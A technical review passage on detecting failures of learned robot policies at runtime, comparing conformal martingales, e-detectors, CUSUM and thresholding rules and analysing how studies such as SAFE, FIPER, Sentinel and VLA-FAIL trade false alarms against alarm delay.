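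Bhattacharyya and Ramdas give an example in which a conformal martingale has not yet raised an alarm when the change comes. They prove that, if the number of normal steps before the change is large, the delay will almost certainly be at least 9% of that number. After 10,000 normal steps, that would be at least 900 more steps. The best possible delay grows only with the logarithm of the number of normal steps. Versions that control the average run length γ can have delays that grow with √γ rather than log γ.

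To shorten the delay, the newer method starts a martingale at every step and combines them, so that some carry little or no history from before the failure. With suitable weights, the combination still bounds the chance of ever raising a false alarm, and its delay approaches the best possible. In a simulation with a Gaussian shift of 1.2 standard deviations and α = 5%, the older method's median delay reached about 350 times the newer method's for the latest changes tested. The theory assumes independent observations, and its optimality results apply when the change comes after a long normal period.

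A robot episode has the opposite problem, because it may contain very few normal scores to rank against. Suppose a failure begins after 10 normal steps, and every failing score is higher than every normal one. The first failing score ranks highest of 11. But the tenth failing score is also ranked against the nine before it, so its p-value can be anywhere up to 0.5. With the bet 0.5/√p, the average log wealth peaks after about 20 failing steps, at the equivalent of a wealth of about 17, just short of the 20 needed for an alarm. Even perfect separation between normal and failing scores therefore doesn't guarantee an alarm, though many rollouts cross the threshold by chance.

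*Monitoring for Shifts at Unknown Times* (2026) calls this effect test-time contamination, because scores from after the change enter the reference set and make later ones look ordinary. The paper also reports that the median delay of one kind of conformal martingale grew about ninefold when the shift came after 4,000 normal samples. Contamination can also affect CUSUM if it keeps updating its estimate of normal. In *Lightweight Change Detection for Adaptive Collective Perception in Dynamic Environments* (2026), the reference level of one such CUSUM drifted towards the new level after a change, and the sum stopped growing.

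### E-detectors

E-detectors are a more general family of rules that bound the average run length. Shin and colleagues define an e-detector as a non-negative quantity M, computed from the data so far, whose average at any stopping time is no larger than the average number of steps taken, as long as nothing has changed. A stopping time is any rule for stopping that uses only past and present data. If the alarm is raised when M reaches γ, the average of M at the alarm is at least γ, so the average number of steps before a false alarm is also at least γ. Applying the same argument to a rule that stops at the alarm or at step T, whichever comes first, shows that the chance of a false alarm within T steps is at most T/γ.

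For example, a failure score x might lie between 0 and 1 and have an expected value of at most 0.1 during normal operation, whatever the previous scores were. The factor 1 + 2(x − 0.1) then averages at most 1. M starts at 0, and each step adds 1 to M and multiplies the result by this factor. For α = 5% over 100 steps, the alarm threshold is 100/0.05 = 2,000. A failure that holds the score at 0.6 makes the factor 2, so M goes from 0 to 2, 6, 14 and so on, and passes 2,000 at the tenth failing step. This rule doesn't require a failing density or a Gaussian assumption.

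The bound on the average run length doesn't require independent or identically distributed scores, but its condition must hold whatever the previous scores were, which is a strong requirement. If a robot's score stays high for several steps during a harmless wobble, the expected value of the next score after a high one is well above 0.1, and the guarantee fails. Shin and colleagues bound the delay only in special cases, such as distributions whose extreme values are sufficiently rare. For this analysis, they typically assume that the data after the change are independent of the data before it.

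In *When the Martingale Never Stops Firing*, Han and Qu (2026) tested what happens when the conditions fail. They used a conformal martingale to monitor forecasting models on data such as electricity use, traffic and weather. With α = 5%, at most about 7 of 135 runs on uncontaminated data should have raised an alarm, but all 135 did. The same code raised an alarm in at most 1 of 60 runs on artificial exchangeable scores, so the forecasting models' scores caused the false alarms, not the code. E-detectors also raised alarms in all 135 runs, at every threshold tested.

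The dependence in that study likely came in part from overlapping forecasts, which closely resemble a robot's overlapping action chunks. The models forecast 96 steps ahead at every step, so consecutive forecasts shared 95 of their 96 target values. But the forecasting runs were much longer than robot episodes, with at least 12,922 steps, and the first alarm came at a median of step 460. The same dependence would therefore cause fewer false alarms in a 50-step rollout. Measuring how many fewer would require successful rollouts.

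### Sequential guarantees on robots

Several control papers use these tools to check whether a mathematical safety argument still holds. *Anytime-Valid Runtime Monitoring of Learned Barrier Certificates* (2026) monitors a barrier certificate, a function meant to show that a controlled system stays out of unsafe states. The monitor multiplies together the evidence against the certificate as it arrives and raises an alarm when the product reaches 1/α, which keeps the chance of any false alarm at or below α. *Anytime-Valid Certification of Robustness Margins for Safe Control via E-Values* (2026) uses the example of a robot that ends up closer to an obstacle than predicted.

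These monitors detect that a model or certificate is wrong, which may happen long before or after a task fails. Their guarantees also concern false alarms rather than detection delay. *Runtime Monitoring of Supermartingale Certificates* (2026) states that it guarantees the false-alarm rate and leaves the monitor's accuracy to experiments.

As of October 2026, Kang and Seo appear to have published the only test of a conformal martingale as a runtime failure alarm for learned robot policies, and no one seems to have published such a test of an e-detector. Their off-road robot drove at five sites that were not in the training data. A learned navigation policy steered it at two of the sites, and a person steered it at the other three. For each of 142 human interventions, annotators marked the earlier moment when continuing first became unsafe. An alarm counted as a detection if it came between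 that moment and the intervention.

Several alarm rules used the same hazard score, with a target of ten false alarms per hour. The score updates twice a second, so this target corresponds to an average run length of 720 steps between false alarms. CUSUM detected 85 events, a one-step threshold detected 53, and the conformal martingale detected 16. At the two sites where the policy was driving, they detected 44, 22 and 4 of 61 events, respectively.

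CUSUM's advantage over the one-step threshold fits the theory, since Kang and Seo report that the score typically rose weakly but persistently over several seconds as a hazard approached. The martingale's poor result is harder to explain. Losing wealth during long stretches of normal driving may have contributed, but the martingale still raised 2 to 20 false alarms per hour, so its wealth cannot have stayed low all the time. It also uses only the rank of each score, so a score slightly above all earlier ones counts as much as one far above them, whereas CUSUM adds the full excess.

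The thresholds are another source of uncertainty. Kang and Seo set them from the first two minutes of normal driving at each site, and a rate of ten false alarms per hour allows only a third of an alarm in that time. Each threshold therefore had to exceed every value in 240 frames, and a single unusual frame could raise it considerably. This probably can't explain a gap as large as 85 detections to 16. However, the test covers only one martingale with one fixed bet, and not the restarted versions that Bhattacharyya and Ramdas designed to reduce the delay.

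## What experiments on robot policies show about the trade-off

Experiments on learned robot policies support the theory that fewer false alarms mean later alarms, but few measure the trade-off directly. Most report one accuracy figure and one alarm time for each detector, either at a single false-alarm target or averaged over several. The clearest evidence comes from studies that changed the threshold or the alarm rule while keeping the policy and rollouts the same.

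The table describes the main studies. Diffusion and flow-matching policies both turn random noise into an action chunk over several small steps.

| Study | Policies | Tasks | Rollouts | Detector learns from |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Xu and colleagues | diffusion and flow matching, one task each | 4 simulated, 2 real | 125 to 2,000 per simulated test, 20 or 50 per real one | successes |
| *SAFE* | OpenVLA, π0, π0-FAST | 18 simulated, 13 real | 500 per VLA on LIBERO, 800 on other simulated tasks, 780 real | successes and failures |
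| Römer and colleagues | diffusion and flow matching, one task each | 3 simulated, 2 real | 300 to 800 per simulated task, 20 per real one | successes |
| *FailureSpot* | OpenVLA, π0, π0-FAST | 10 simulated | 500 per VLA | successes and failures |
| VLA-TuG | π0.5 and NVIDIA's GR00T N1.7 | 228 simulated, 8 real | 3,180 in total | successes and failures |

### Changing the false-alarm target

Xu and colleagues varied α from 1% to 10% for their score of how unfamiliar the observations are. In simulation, a higher α led to more detected failures and more false alarms, as expected. On the real robot, neither rate changed much. The researchers attribute this to the small number of rollouts, and the calibration data for the towel-folding task support this explanation. In that task, 7 successful rollouts set the average score and 23 set the margin above it. Without interpolation, ten values of α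 between 1% and 10% can select only from the three largest of the 23 margins.

The test set also had few failures. The flow-matching policy folded the towel in 48 of 50 ordinary rollouts, leaving only two failures, so the detection rate could only be 0%, 50% or 100%. The simulated tests are much more informative because they use about 900 successful rollouts for calibration on one task and 1,000 or 2,000 rollouts for testing. However, this sweep covers only the two error rates, not the alarm times.

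*SAFE* calibrated thresholds on seen tasks, applied them to unseen ones, and plotted balanced accuracy against normalised alarm time at each α, counting a missed failure as an alarm at the time limit. Such a curve always starts and ends at 50% balanced accuracy, at time 0 when the threshold is so low that every rollout triggers an alarm immediately, and at time 1 when it is so high that none does.

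With an informative score, balanced accuracy peaks between these ends. Loosening a very strict target therefore makes alarms earlier and raises balanced accuracy up to the peak, after which earlier alarms reduce it. An operator who chooses α = 1% out of caution may be on the strict side of the peak, where a looser target would improve both detection time and balanced accuracy.

The two versions of SAFE's detector had the best curves for OpenVLA on LIBERO and for a version of π0 on SimplerEnv, a set of simulated copies of real robot tasks. They matched the best alternatives for π0 and π0-FAST on LIBERO. But in three of five test settings, including the real robot, the false-alarm rate exceeded the target α because the unseen tasks differed from the calibration tasks. Two detectors with the same α can therefore have different false-alarm rates, and the one with more false alarms has an advantage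 in detection speed.

In *SAFE*, the accumulating version of the detector flagged 40% of π0-FAST's failures on LIBERO right after the first step, at α = 15%. The robot had hardly moved by then, so the detector may have recognized tasks on which the policy often fails. That would be a legitimate forecast, but it would also cause false alarms whenever the policy succeeded at one of those tasks.

Two of the other test settings show how well the detector works when it cannot use task difficulty to predict failure. In SimplerEnv, *SAFE* evaluated two robots separately, each on only one unseen task, so the failures and successes being compared came from the same task. The AUC, the chance that a failed rollout scored higher than a successful one, was 84.8%, where random guessing would give 50%. On the real robot, every task had 30 successes and 30 failures, so knowing the task did not help predict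 the outcome. The AUC on unseen tasks was only 64.2%. The detector can therefore tell failing attempts from successful ones at the same task, but how well it does so varies greatly.

Römer and colleagues varied the target between 1% and 10% and found no best value. A stricter target reduced both detections and false alarms, and the effects largely cancelled out, so accuracy stayed about the same. A monitor's behavior can change a lot even when its accuracy barely does. In their simulated task of pushing a T-shaped block, two monitors both had a balanced accuracy of 71%, but one detected 98% of failures and raised false alarms in 56% of successful rollouts, while the other detected 49% and raised false alarms in 7%.

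### Constant and time-varying thresholds

Replacing a constant threshold with one that varies over an episode can move alarms by hundreds of steps. Xu and colleagues tested Agia's action-consistency score with its original constant threshold and with a time-varying one that accounts for how the score usually changes during successful rollouts. They ran four simulated tasks in ordinary conditions and again with a camera that moved 10 cm upwards during the rollout. The table gives average times in simulator steps.

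| Task | Successful rollout ends | Alarm with constant threshold | Alarm with time-varying threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Put a square nut on a peg | 151 | 352 | 119 |
| Same, camera moved | 195 | 373 | 118 |
| Pass a hammer between two arms | 469 | 655 | 313 |
| Same, camera moved | 484 | 638 | 241 |
| Assemble a frame and hang a tool | 480 | 662 | 295 |
| Same, camera moved | 505 | 675 | 304 |
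| Move a can | 116 | 384 | 306 |
| Same, camera moved | 116 | 386 | 208 |

In all eight conditions, the average alarm with the constant threshold came after the average successful rollout had finished. A fixed time limit, which doesn't use the policy's actions, could have done better on some tasks. Successful rollouts of the nut task took 151 steps on average, with a standard deviation of 20. An alarm at step 211, three standard deviations above that average, would have come 141 steps before the monitor's average alarm.

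With the time-varying threshold, the average alarm came earlier in all eight conditions, and in six of them it came before the average successful rollout ended. The threshold also detected far more failures on the nut task in ordinary conditions. There, Xu and colleagues' weighted accuracy, which weights the detection rate by the share of successful rollouts (about 90%), rose from 0.38 to 0.76. The detection rate must therefore have risen from between 31% and 42% to between 73% and 84%, whatever the false-alarm rates were.

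The earlier alarms came with lower weighted accuracy in three of the eight conditions. The largest drop, from 0.72 to 0.46, was for the hammer task with the moved camera. In ordinary conditions on the can task, the policy succeeded so often that weighted accuracy was almost the same as the detection rate. Weighted accuracy there fell from about 0.31 to 0.22, so the time-varying threshold was faster but missed even more failures.

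In the experiments of Römer and colleagues, time-varying thresholds did not lead to earlier alarms. When they calibrated both kinds of threshold on whole rollouts, the average alarm came at 0.47 of the time limit with the time-varying threshold and 0.45 with the constant one. The results probably differ from Agia's because Agia's score accumulates over the episode, so a time-varying threshold can start low and rise with the total, while a constant one has to be near the final total from the start. A time-varying threshold helps much less if the score uses only recent steps.

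### The price of FIPER's earlier alarms

FIPER, a monitor by Römer and colleagues, combines an observation score with an action score. The observation score is the error of a network trained to imitate a fixed random network on observations from successful rollouts. This error grows when an observation is unfamiliar. The action score is entropy, which measures how evenly the sampled positions spread over small cells in space. If half the sampled actions lead left around an obstacle and half lead right, the entropy is low as long as each group is tight, however far apart the groups are. The variance would be high, even though the policy has two good plans.

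FIPER raises an alarm only if both scores exceed their thresholds. Römer and colleagues also tested a rule that raises an alarm if either score exceeds its threshold, and they tried each rule with three kinds of threshold. Two kinds are based on whole rollouts and come with a guarantee on false alarms. The third treats each step separately and has no such guarantee. The results are averaged over five tasks and over targets from 1% to 10%.

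| Alarm when high | Threshold | Detection rate | False-alarm rate | Mean alarm time, detected failures | Mean alarm time, misses counted as 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| both scores | constant, whole rollout | 59% | 13% | 0.45 | 0.65 |
| both scores | time-varying, whole rollout | 72% | 16% | 0.47 | 0.60 |
| both scores | time-varying, each step separately | 91% | 35% | 0.30 | 0.35 |
| either score | constant, whole rollout | 93% | 57% | 0.20 | 0.25 |
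| either score | time-varying, whole rollout | 98% | 82% | 0.08 | 0.10 |
| either score | time-varying, each step separately | 100% | 95% | 0.02 | 0.03 |

The last column can be calculated from the timestep-wise accuracy that Römer and colleagues report, because that measure treats a miss as an alarm at the time limit. When misses are included, each row has earlier alarms and more false alarms than the row above, so none of the six versions avoids the trade-off.

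The published headline results, a balanced accuracy of 0.78 and an alarm time of 0.30, come from the third row. That version has the highest timestep-wise accuracy, and its threshold is the one the guarantee does not cover. Its false-alarm rate of 35% is more than six times the average target of 5.5%. The time-varying threshold with a guarantee has the same balanced accuracy, but it raises false alarms in 16% of successful rollouts and its average alarm comes later, at 0.47.

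The better of the two thresholds depends on how often the policy fails. Suppose it fails in 500 of 1,000 rollouts. With the faster threshold instead of the guaranteed one, the monitor detects 95 more failures and raises 95 more false alarms. If the policy fails in only 100 rollouts, the monitor detects 19 more failures and raises 171 more false alarms, or nine for each extra detection. Römer and colleagues suggest more sensitive monitors for surgery and more conservative ones for logistics, where a misplaced object is often harmless and a person has to check every alarm.

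Further down the table, earlier alarms bring many more false alarms. The step from the second row to the third brings alarms forward by a quarter of the time limit and adds 19 percentage points of false alarms. The step to the fourth row brings them forward by only another tenth of the limit and adds 22 points. In the last row, the monitor is close to useless. Raising an alarm at the first step of a random 95% of rollouts would give a mean time of 0.05, counting misses as 1, compared with 0.03 for this monitor.

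### Thresholds from ten real rollouts

Römer and colleagues had only ten successful rollouts for each of the two real-robot tasks, too few for the conformal guarantee at any of their targets except 10%. The per-step threshold behind their main results does not use the conformal formula.

The paper's main text defines that threshold as a quantile of the calibration scores at each step. Its appendix instead uses the average score plus a multiple of the standard deviation, with the multiple taken from a Gaussian distribution. With ten rollouts, an ordinary quantile can never exceed the highest of the ten scores, so stricter targets would hardly change it. The Gaussian formula always gives a finite threshold, 1.28 standard deviations above the average for a 10% target and 2.33 for a 1% target. But it assumes the scores follow a particular distribution, which conformal calibration is meant to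 avoid. It also estimates the average from some of the ten rollouts and the standard deviation from the rest, so both estimates are rough.

The guaranteed time-varying threshold needs the same split, so it has even less data for its guarantee than the constant threshold. If five rollouts set the average and five set the margin, using the largest of the five margins guarantees only that the false-alarm rate is at most 16.7%. The 1% to 10% targets on the real robot are best read as sensitivity settings for the monitor, not as bounds on its errors.

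### What combining two scores adds

In the comparison of alarm rules with constant thresholds, requiring both scores to be high cuts the false-alarm rate from 57% to 13%, but it also lowers the detection rate from 93% to 59%. A more useful comparison is between this combined rule and the action score alone, which is the better of the two scores. If the action score does as well by itself, the observation score adds complexity without improving performance.

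On the three simulated tasks, which account for 1,500 of the 1,540 test rollouts, adding the observation score changed the detection rate by at most one percentage point per task and the false-alarm rate by at most three. Average balanced accuracy on these tasks was 70% with or without the score. FIPER's average across all tasks is higher, at 78%, because Römer and colleagues give every task equal weight, so the 40 real rollouts determine two-fifths of that average.

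The benefit appears on the real robots. When a mobile robot pushed a chair into place, the combination cut the false-alarm rate from 40% to 7%, and the average alarm came less than one policy step later, at 0.27 of the 22-step limit instead of 0.23. When an arm folded a rope into a pretzel, the false-alarm rate fell only from 36% to 30%, while the average alarm moved from 0.13 to 0.33 of the limit, or from about step 9 to step 23. The test included only ten successful pretzels, so the reduction amounts to less than one false alarm, which is a small improvement for a 14-step delay. The chair result is impressive, but it is based on 20 rollouts.

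### How long a window should be

A longer window averages out isolated odd images, so it usually makes alarms more accurate but later. Römer and colleagues searched for the best length between 1 and 50 policy steps and found that it depended on the score. It was 1 step for their observation score on its own, 15 for Agia's action-consistency score and 45 for their action score. FIPER worked best with windows of 25 and 50 steps for its two scores.

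These windows are longer than some of the episodes. The chair task lasts at most 22 policy steps, so both of FIPER's windows cover the whole episode. The T-shaped block task lasts at most 38 steps, so the 50-step window covers that whole episode too. In these cases the windowed score is the same as an accumulated score, even though FIPER presents windows as the faster alternative to accumulation. The per-step threshold rises with the accumulated score, which probably prevents most of the delay that accumulation would otherwise cause. The results therefore do not show that short memory is always better.

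The search also favours methods with more settings. Römer and colleagues chose each method's window and threshold type by its timestep-wise accuracy on the same five tasks they used to report that accuracy. A method with a single score has 150 possible combinations, from 50 windows and three threshold types, while FIPER has two windows and so up to 7,500. FIPER averages 0.65 and the action score alone averages 0.63, a difference small enough that the selection could matter. A fair test would choose the settings on some tasks and report results on others.

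The choice of threshold also complicates comparisons between scores. On the three simulated tasks, the action score detected 76%, 84% and 99% of failures, while Agia's score detected 9%, 35% and 49%. The researchers attribute this gap to there being several valid ways to do each task, which can make consecutive action chunks disagree even when nothing is wrong. But the action score used the sensitive per-step threshold, while Agia's used a constant one. The false-alarm rates were 39% to 57% for the action score and 4% to 14% for Agia's, so part of the gap in detection comes from accepting more false alarms.

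### Alarms compared with the onset of failure

An early alarm in a long episode may still come after the robot's mistake, so labels of when the failure began give a stricter test. With π0 and π0-FAST, *SAFE* found that its accumulating detector could raise alarms before the failure time marked by a person. But in its real-robot examples, the alarm came after the policy had frozen or the object had slipped from the gripper. These alarms detected failures rather than predicting them, though they may still be useful.

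In *Hide-and-Seek in Trajectories*, the average alarm came slightly before the labelled onset in all four settings. These leads are small enough for labelling errors to matter, and because they are averages, they do not show how many individual alarms came in time.

*FailureSpot* compares individual steps, not whole rollouts. On unseen tasks with π0, it reaches a step-level AUC of 90.5%, compared with 76.6% for the accumulating version of SAFE's score. This is a large improvement in recognizing failing steps, but it doesn't show how much alarm time improves, because the AUC counts a step just after the onset of failure the same as a step near the time limit.

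Suppose a failure lasts 40 steps. The score stays at its normal level for the first 10 steps, then rises above every normal score for the remaining 30. A late step always scores higher than a normal one, and an early step does so half the time, so the step-level AUC is 0.75 + 0.25 × 0.5, or 87.5%. But with a threshold high enough to avoid false alarms, the alarm comes at least 10 steps after the onset, or four seconds at 0.4 seconds per step. A detector with a high step-level AUC can therefore still raise the alarm too late to save a slipping mug.

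Of these measures, the early-detection area tests early warning most directly. In *Failure Prediction and Classification in Vision-Language-Action Models Via Calibrated Latent Probing*, VLA-TuG's area on unseen tasks was up to 30% higher than that of the strongest learned alternative. On the real robot's unseen task, VLA-TuG scored only slightly higher than SAFE's detector. Its score was 25.8%, where chance is 20% and perfect early detection is 100%.

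On an unfamiliar task outside simulation, neither detector gave much reliable warning before the onset, though both may have raised useful alarms shortly after it.

### Seen and unseen tasks

A detector that learns what success looks like on familiar tasks can do well on them but mistake the normal features of a new task for signs of failure. This can happen with the Mahalanobis distance, which measures how far the policy's internal features lie from a group of training features, allowing for how much those training features normally vary in each direction. *SAFE* used the distance from successful rollouts minus the distance from failed ones as a failure score.

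| Test setting in SAFE | Mahalanobis, seen | Mahalanobis, unseen | SAFE's accumulating score, seen | SAFE's accumulating score, unseen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA, LIBERO | 62.0% | 58.9% | 72.7% | 73.5% |
| π0-FAST, LIBERO | 93.6% | 83.8% | 90.1% | 80.4% |
| π0, LIBERO | 77.1% | 74.3% | 73.5% | 73.3% |
| π0, SimplerEnv | 88.4% | 52.8% | 89.5% | 84.8% |
| π0-FAST, real robot | 75.5% | 53.9% | 86.8% | 64.2% |

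The figures are AUCs, so 50% is chance. With π0-FAST on LIBERO, the simple distance had the highest AUC of any method on seen tasks. On SimplerEnv and the real robot, its AUC fell almost to chance on unseen tasks. The SimplerEnv result had a standard deviation of 32 points across three choices of unseen tasks, so the exact figure is unreliable. Similarly, in the VLA-TuG study, a Mahalanobis distance led on some seen tasks but fell behind on unseen ones.

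Learning from failures on several tasks reduced this problem but did not remove it. SAFE's accumulating score lost less than five points on SimplerEnv but more than 22 on the real robot. SAFE suggests that the real tasks were more varied and their failures had less in common. This is plausible, because many of π0-FAST's simulated failures ended the same way, with unstable actions that moved the arm out of view. A detector that learns this pattern will recognize it in a new task. The real robot's failures, such as dropped marker pens, missed buttons and cloths that stay folded, may not share a pattern.

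### Why the results do not form a ranking

These studies report alarm times differently. Römer and colleagues average over detected failures only, while *SAFE* counts each missed failure as an alarm at the time limit. Switching from the first rule to the second raises the average alarm time for FIPER with a constant threshold from 0.45 to 0.65 of the time limit. Xu and colleagues report alarm times in steps rather than as fractions of the limit. Huang and colleagues plot them against an F1 score, which depends on the policy's failure rate.

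Results also differ because of episode length. In LIBERO, a rollout stops when the robot succeeds, but in SimplerEnv and on SAFE's real robot it continues to a fixed limit, which gives a monitor extra time to raise a false alarm after the task is complete. Because successful LIBERO rollouts end early, a detector that only tracked elapsed time could distinguish them from failures. *SAFE* corrected its LIBERO AUCs for this by scoring every rollout of a task only up to the length of the shortest one. Studies without this correction can report higher figures for the same detector.

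Studies also implement the same named method differently. Xu and colleagues ran Agia's action-consistency score with 256 sampled chunks and accumulated it. *SAFE* sampled only ten chunks because large VLAs are slow. Römer and colleagues used a 15-step window for their main comparison. A poor result for the score in one of these studies is therefore weak evidence about the versions in the others.

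Changing the policy can reverse the result even when the version of the score and the tasks stay the same. On SAFE's unseen LIBERO tasks, Agia's score had the highest AUC of any method with π0-FAST, 85.3%, but with π0 its AUC was 47.9%, slightly worse than guessing. The score is designed to detect erratic actions, which failing π0-FAST policies often produce. It misses failures in which a policy reaches for the wrong place without acting erratically.

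Several effects have the same direction across studies. Within a study, more sensitive thresholds detect more failures and raise more false alarms, and detectors usually do worse on unfamiliar tasks. Many false alarms also occur when the robot is having real trouble, as in the jittery successes Xu and colleagues saw and the missed grasps Rao and colleagues found. A better score would not necessarily remove these alarms, because the robot was at risk of failing when the monitor raised them.

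## Slow task drift and sudden hazardous failures

A monitor has much more time to detect some failures than others. If a robot hovers over a table until time runs out, the monitor can collect dozens of failure scores before anyone has to act. But a glass that the robot sweeps off an 80 cm high table lands after 0.4 seconds, about one policy step.

### Speed and severity

Slow task drift and sudden hazardous failures differ in speed and severity. Speed is how quickly a failure goes from its first detectable sign to its consequence, such as a fall, a collision or running out of time. Severity is how much harm the consequence does. Slow failures are often harmless and sudden ones are often dangerous, but all four combinations of speed and severity occur.

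| | Mild harm | Severe harm |
|---|---|---|
| Slow | The robot misses the same grasp until time runs out | The robot calmly sorts the wrong medicine into a patient's tray |
| Sudden | A sponge slips out of the gripper | The arm swings into a person, or the gripper crushes a glass vial |

Slow failures, or drift, include stalling, repeating a failed grasp and working confidently on the wrong object. They give a monitor time to add up weak evidence. In a sudden failure, the first clear sign may come less than one policy step before the consequence. An arm moving at 1 metre per second covers 40 cm in a 0.4-second step.

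The speed of a failure limits how much evidence a monitor can gather, and its severity determines how much harm a missed or late alarm can cause. The sponge falls quickly, but the robot can pick it up again, so an alarm five seconds later is still useful. With the medicine, the monitor has plenty of time, but a miss could injure someone, so a high detection rate matters more than a fast response. Only failures that are both sudden and severe require an alarm within a fraction of a second.

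### Sentinel's two detectors

The 2024 preprint *Unpacking Failure Modes of Generative Policies* introduced the idea of giving different kinds of failure their own detectors, along with a monitor called Sentinel. Sentinel sorts failures by how the policy behaves. In an erratic failure, the policy keeps changing its plan. In a task-progression failure, it acts consistently but does not get closer to completing the task. Any failure that is not erratic counts as a task-progression failure.

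Agia uses the action-consistency score to detect erratic failures, because an erratic robot may knock things over or end up in a state that is hard to reset. A vision-language model monitors for other failures. It receives the video so far, a description of the task, the elapsed time and the time limit, which helps it distinguish a slow robot from a stuck one. It then writes out its reasoning and answers "ok" or "failure".

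In one simulated test, two mobile robots had to close a box. The failures were mainly erratic. The detection and false-alarm rates below cover boxes of familiar and unfamiliar sizes, but the alarm times cover only unfamiliar sizes.

| Detector | Detection rate | False-alarm rate | Mean alarm time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Action consistency | 99% | 6% | 14.7 s |
| GPT-4o with video | 77% | 9% | 21.0 s |
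| Either one (Sentinel) | 100% | 13% | 14.3 s |

For these failures, the vision-language model added almost nothing except false alarms. It was even less useful when given a single image instead of a video, because it reported a failure in every rollout, including the successful ones.

In tests where the robots mostly stalled or drifted off course, action consistency alone detected 44% of failures. Adding the model increased this to 93%, but also raised the false-alarm rate by 7 percentage points. In the published version, Agia, Sinha and colleagues (2025) report that Sentinel detected 18% more failures across all the tests than either detector alone.

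On the real chair-pushing task, GPT-4o detected 9 of 10 failures with no false alarms. The consistency score detected 8, and the two together detected all 10 with one false alarm. The mean alarm time was 12.9 seconds for GPT-4o and 9.8 seconds for the consistency score. But GPT-4o took 14 seconds on average to answer, so the 12.9 seconds is probably the time of the last image in the video, not when the answer arrived. If so, the robot would get the alarm about 27 seconds into the rollout.

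Agia considers this delay acceptable because task-progression failures don't need urgent intervention. That is true when a robot stalls, but not when a policy acts consistently while setting a glass down just past the edge of a table. Sentinel would leave this failure to its slow detector, although the glass would break within half a second of its release. The consistency of a policy's actions therefore doesn't indicate how fast a failure will develop or how much harm it will do.

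### How different policies fail

The right detector also depends on the policy. *FailureSpot* found three recurring patterns in failed rollouts on LIBERO's ten long tasks, each typical of one VLA. π0 tended to repeat a failed grasp, and its consecutive action chunks were very similar. π0-FAST more often swung the arm widely, and its chunks were inconsistent with each other. OpenVLA frequently stopped making progress, with the gripper almost still and actions close to zero.

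A consistency score should detect the swinging well and the repeated grasps poorly, and FailureSpot's results fit this. The study tested a version of Agia's score that needs only one sampled chunk per step. On unseen tasks, a failing step scored higher than a normal one 83.9% of the time with π0-FAST, but only 64.2% with π0.

Adding more signals to a single score does not necessarily solve the problem. *FailureSpot*'s automatic training signal is a weighted sum of the disagreement between chunks and the size of the movements. With fixed weights, larger movements either raise the sum or lower it, so the sum cannot distinguish both wild swinging and complete stillness from normal movement. When *FailureSpot* trained a small network on this signal alone, the network ranked failing steps above normal ones 73.3% of the time with π0-FAST but only 30.7% of the time with π0, where failing steps usually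 scored lower than normal ones. Exact labels later corrected this, but separate detectors avoid representing opposite symptoms with one number.

*VLA-FAIL* (June 2026) uses two scores and raises an alarm if either crosses its threshold. The consistency score compares the planned gripper positions in two consecutive chunks at the moments where they overlap. It divides the difference by the distance the gripper covers during the overlap, so a 1 cm disagreement raises the score more in a slow, precise movement than in a fast one. The feature distance is the Mahalanobis distance between the VLA's current internal features and those from its training data. The VLA normally starts each chunk from new random noise, which would also change the features, so the feature distance always uses the same noise.

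The two scores detect different failures. The consistency score works well when the robot makes rapid, jerky movements. The feature distance often does better when the robot retries an action in an endless loop or falls back on a default movement that doesn't fit the scene. This comparison is based on detection rates from three of the real-robot tests, where each score had a 5% false-alarm target.

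| Task and policy | Consistency | Feature distance | Either |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stack two small blocks, X-VLA | 47% | 7% | 52% |
| Put cubes in a drawer, X-VLA | 40% | 96% | 96% |
| Stack two T-shaped objects, π0.5 | 35% | 53% | 66% |

False alarms were rare in these three tests, at 7% for the feature distance in the drawer task and 0% otherwise. The detection rates are rough, because each threshold was based on only 20 successful rollouts and one unusual rollout could raise it a lot. Still, the block and drawer tasks show that a monitor relying on one score can miss many failures. Neither score reliably catches a policy that confidently stops or ignores its instruction, since its actions and features can both look normal. *VLA-FAIL* suggests adding a vision-language model for such cases, as Sentinel does.

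With X-VLA, the feature distance usually detected failures faster than the consistency score. On LIBERO-Plus, its average AUCPDT, which combines precision and alarm time (lower is better), was 0.20, compared with 0.27 for the consistency score. With π0.5, however, the feature distance did worse, at 0.52 compared with 0.46. The feature distance is therefore not a reliable early warning for every VLA.

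The consistency score detects jerky movements best, but it reacts with a delay because it needs heavy smoothing over time, whereas the feature distance needs none. This delay is a problem because jerky movements are the more likely of the two kinds of failure to hurt someone.

### What smoothing costs

Policies sometimes change their plans for good reasons, so a single disagreement between chunks means little. *VLA-FAIL* therefore uses an exponential moving average. If xₜ is the latest consistency score, the smoothed score is

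Sₜ = 0.9 × Sₜ₋₁ + 0.1 × xₜ.

If the raw score jumps from 0 to 1 and stays there, the smoothed score after n steps is 1 − 0.9ⁿ. It is 0.10 after one step, 0.52 after 7 steps and 0.90 after 22. At 0.4 seconds per step, the smoothed score takes 2.8 seconds to reflect half of the jump and 8.8 seconds to reflect 90% of it.

The delay before an alarm depends on how large the jump is compared with the threshold.

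| Size of the jump | Steps until the alarm | Time at 0.4 s per step |
|---|---|---|
| 1.1 times the threshold | 23 | 9.2 s |
| 2 times | 7 | 2.8 s |
| 5 times | 3 | 1.2 s |
| 10 times | 1 | 0.4 s |

A very large jump still triggers an alarm at once, but only if the raw score reaches ten times the threshold. Without smoothing, reaching the threshold would be enough.

This comparison slightly understates the performance of smoothing, which also reduces noise and so permits a lower threshold. In the earlier example of independent Gaussian scores with a standard deviation of 1, a 5% false-alarm target over 100 steps required a threshold of 3.28. Smoothing with a coefficient of 0.9 reduces the standard deviation to √(0.1/1.9), or 0.23, so a threshold of about 0.75 is enough. If a failure raises the mean score by 2, the smoothed score crosses its threshold after about 5 steps, while the unsmoothed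 score takes 10 on average. If the failure raises the mean by 5, the smoothed score takes 2 steps and the unsmoothed score takes 1.

Smoothing therefore speeds up detection of modest, lasting changes but slows detection of large, sudden ones. Because a robot's successive scores resemble each other, averaging removes less noise than in this example, and the threshold can't drop as far.

A monitor can keep some of the raw signal's speed by adding the latest value to the moving average. *FailureSpot* does this in its training signal, with a coefficient of 0.8. When the raw signal jumps from 0 to 1, the sum rises to 1.2 at the first step, which is 60% of its final value of 2. The moving average alone would reach only 20% of its final value at that step.

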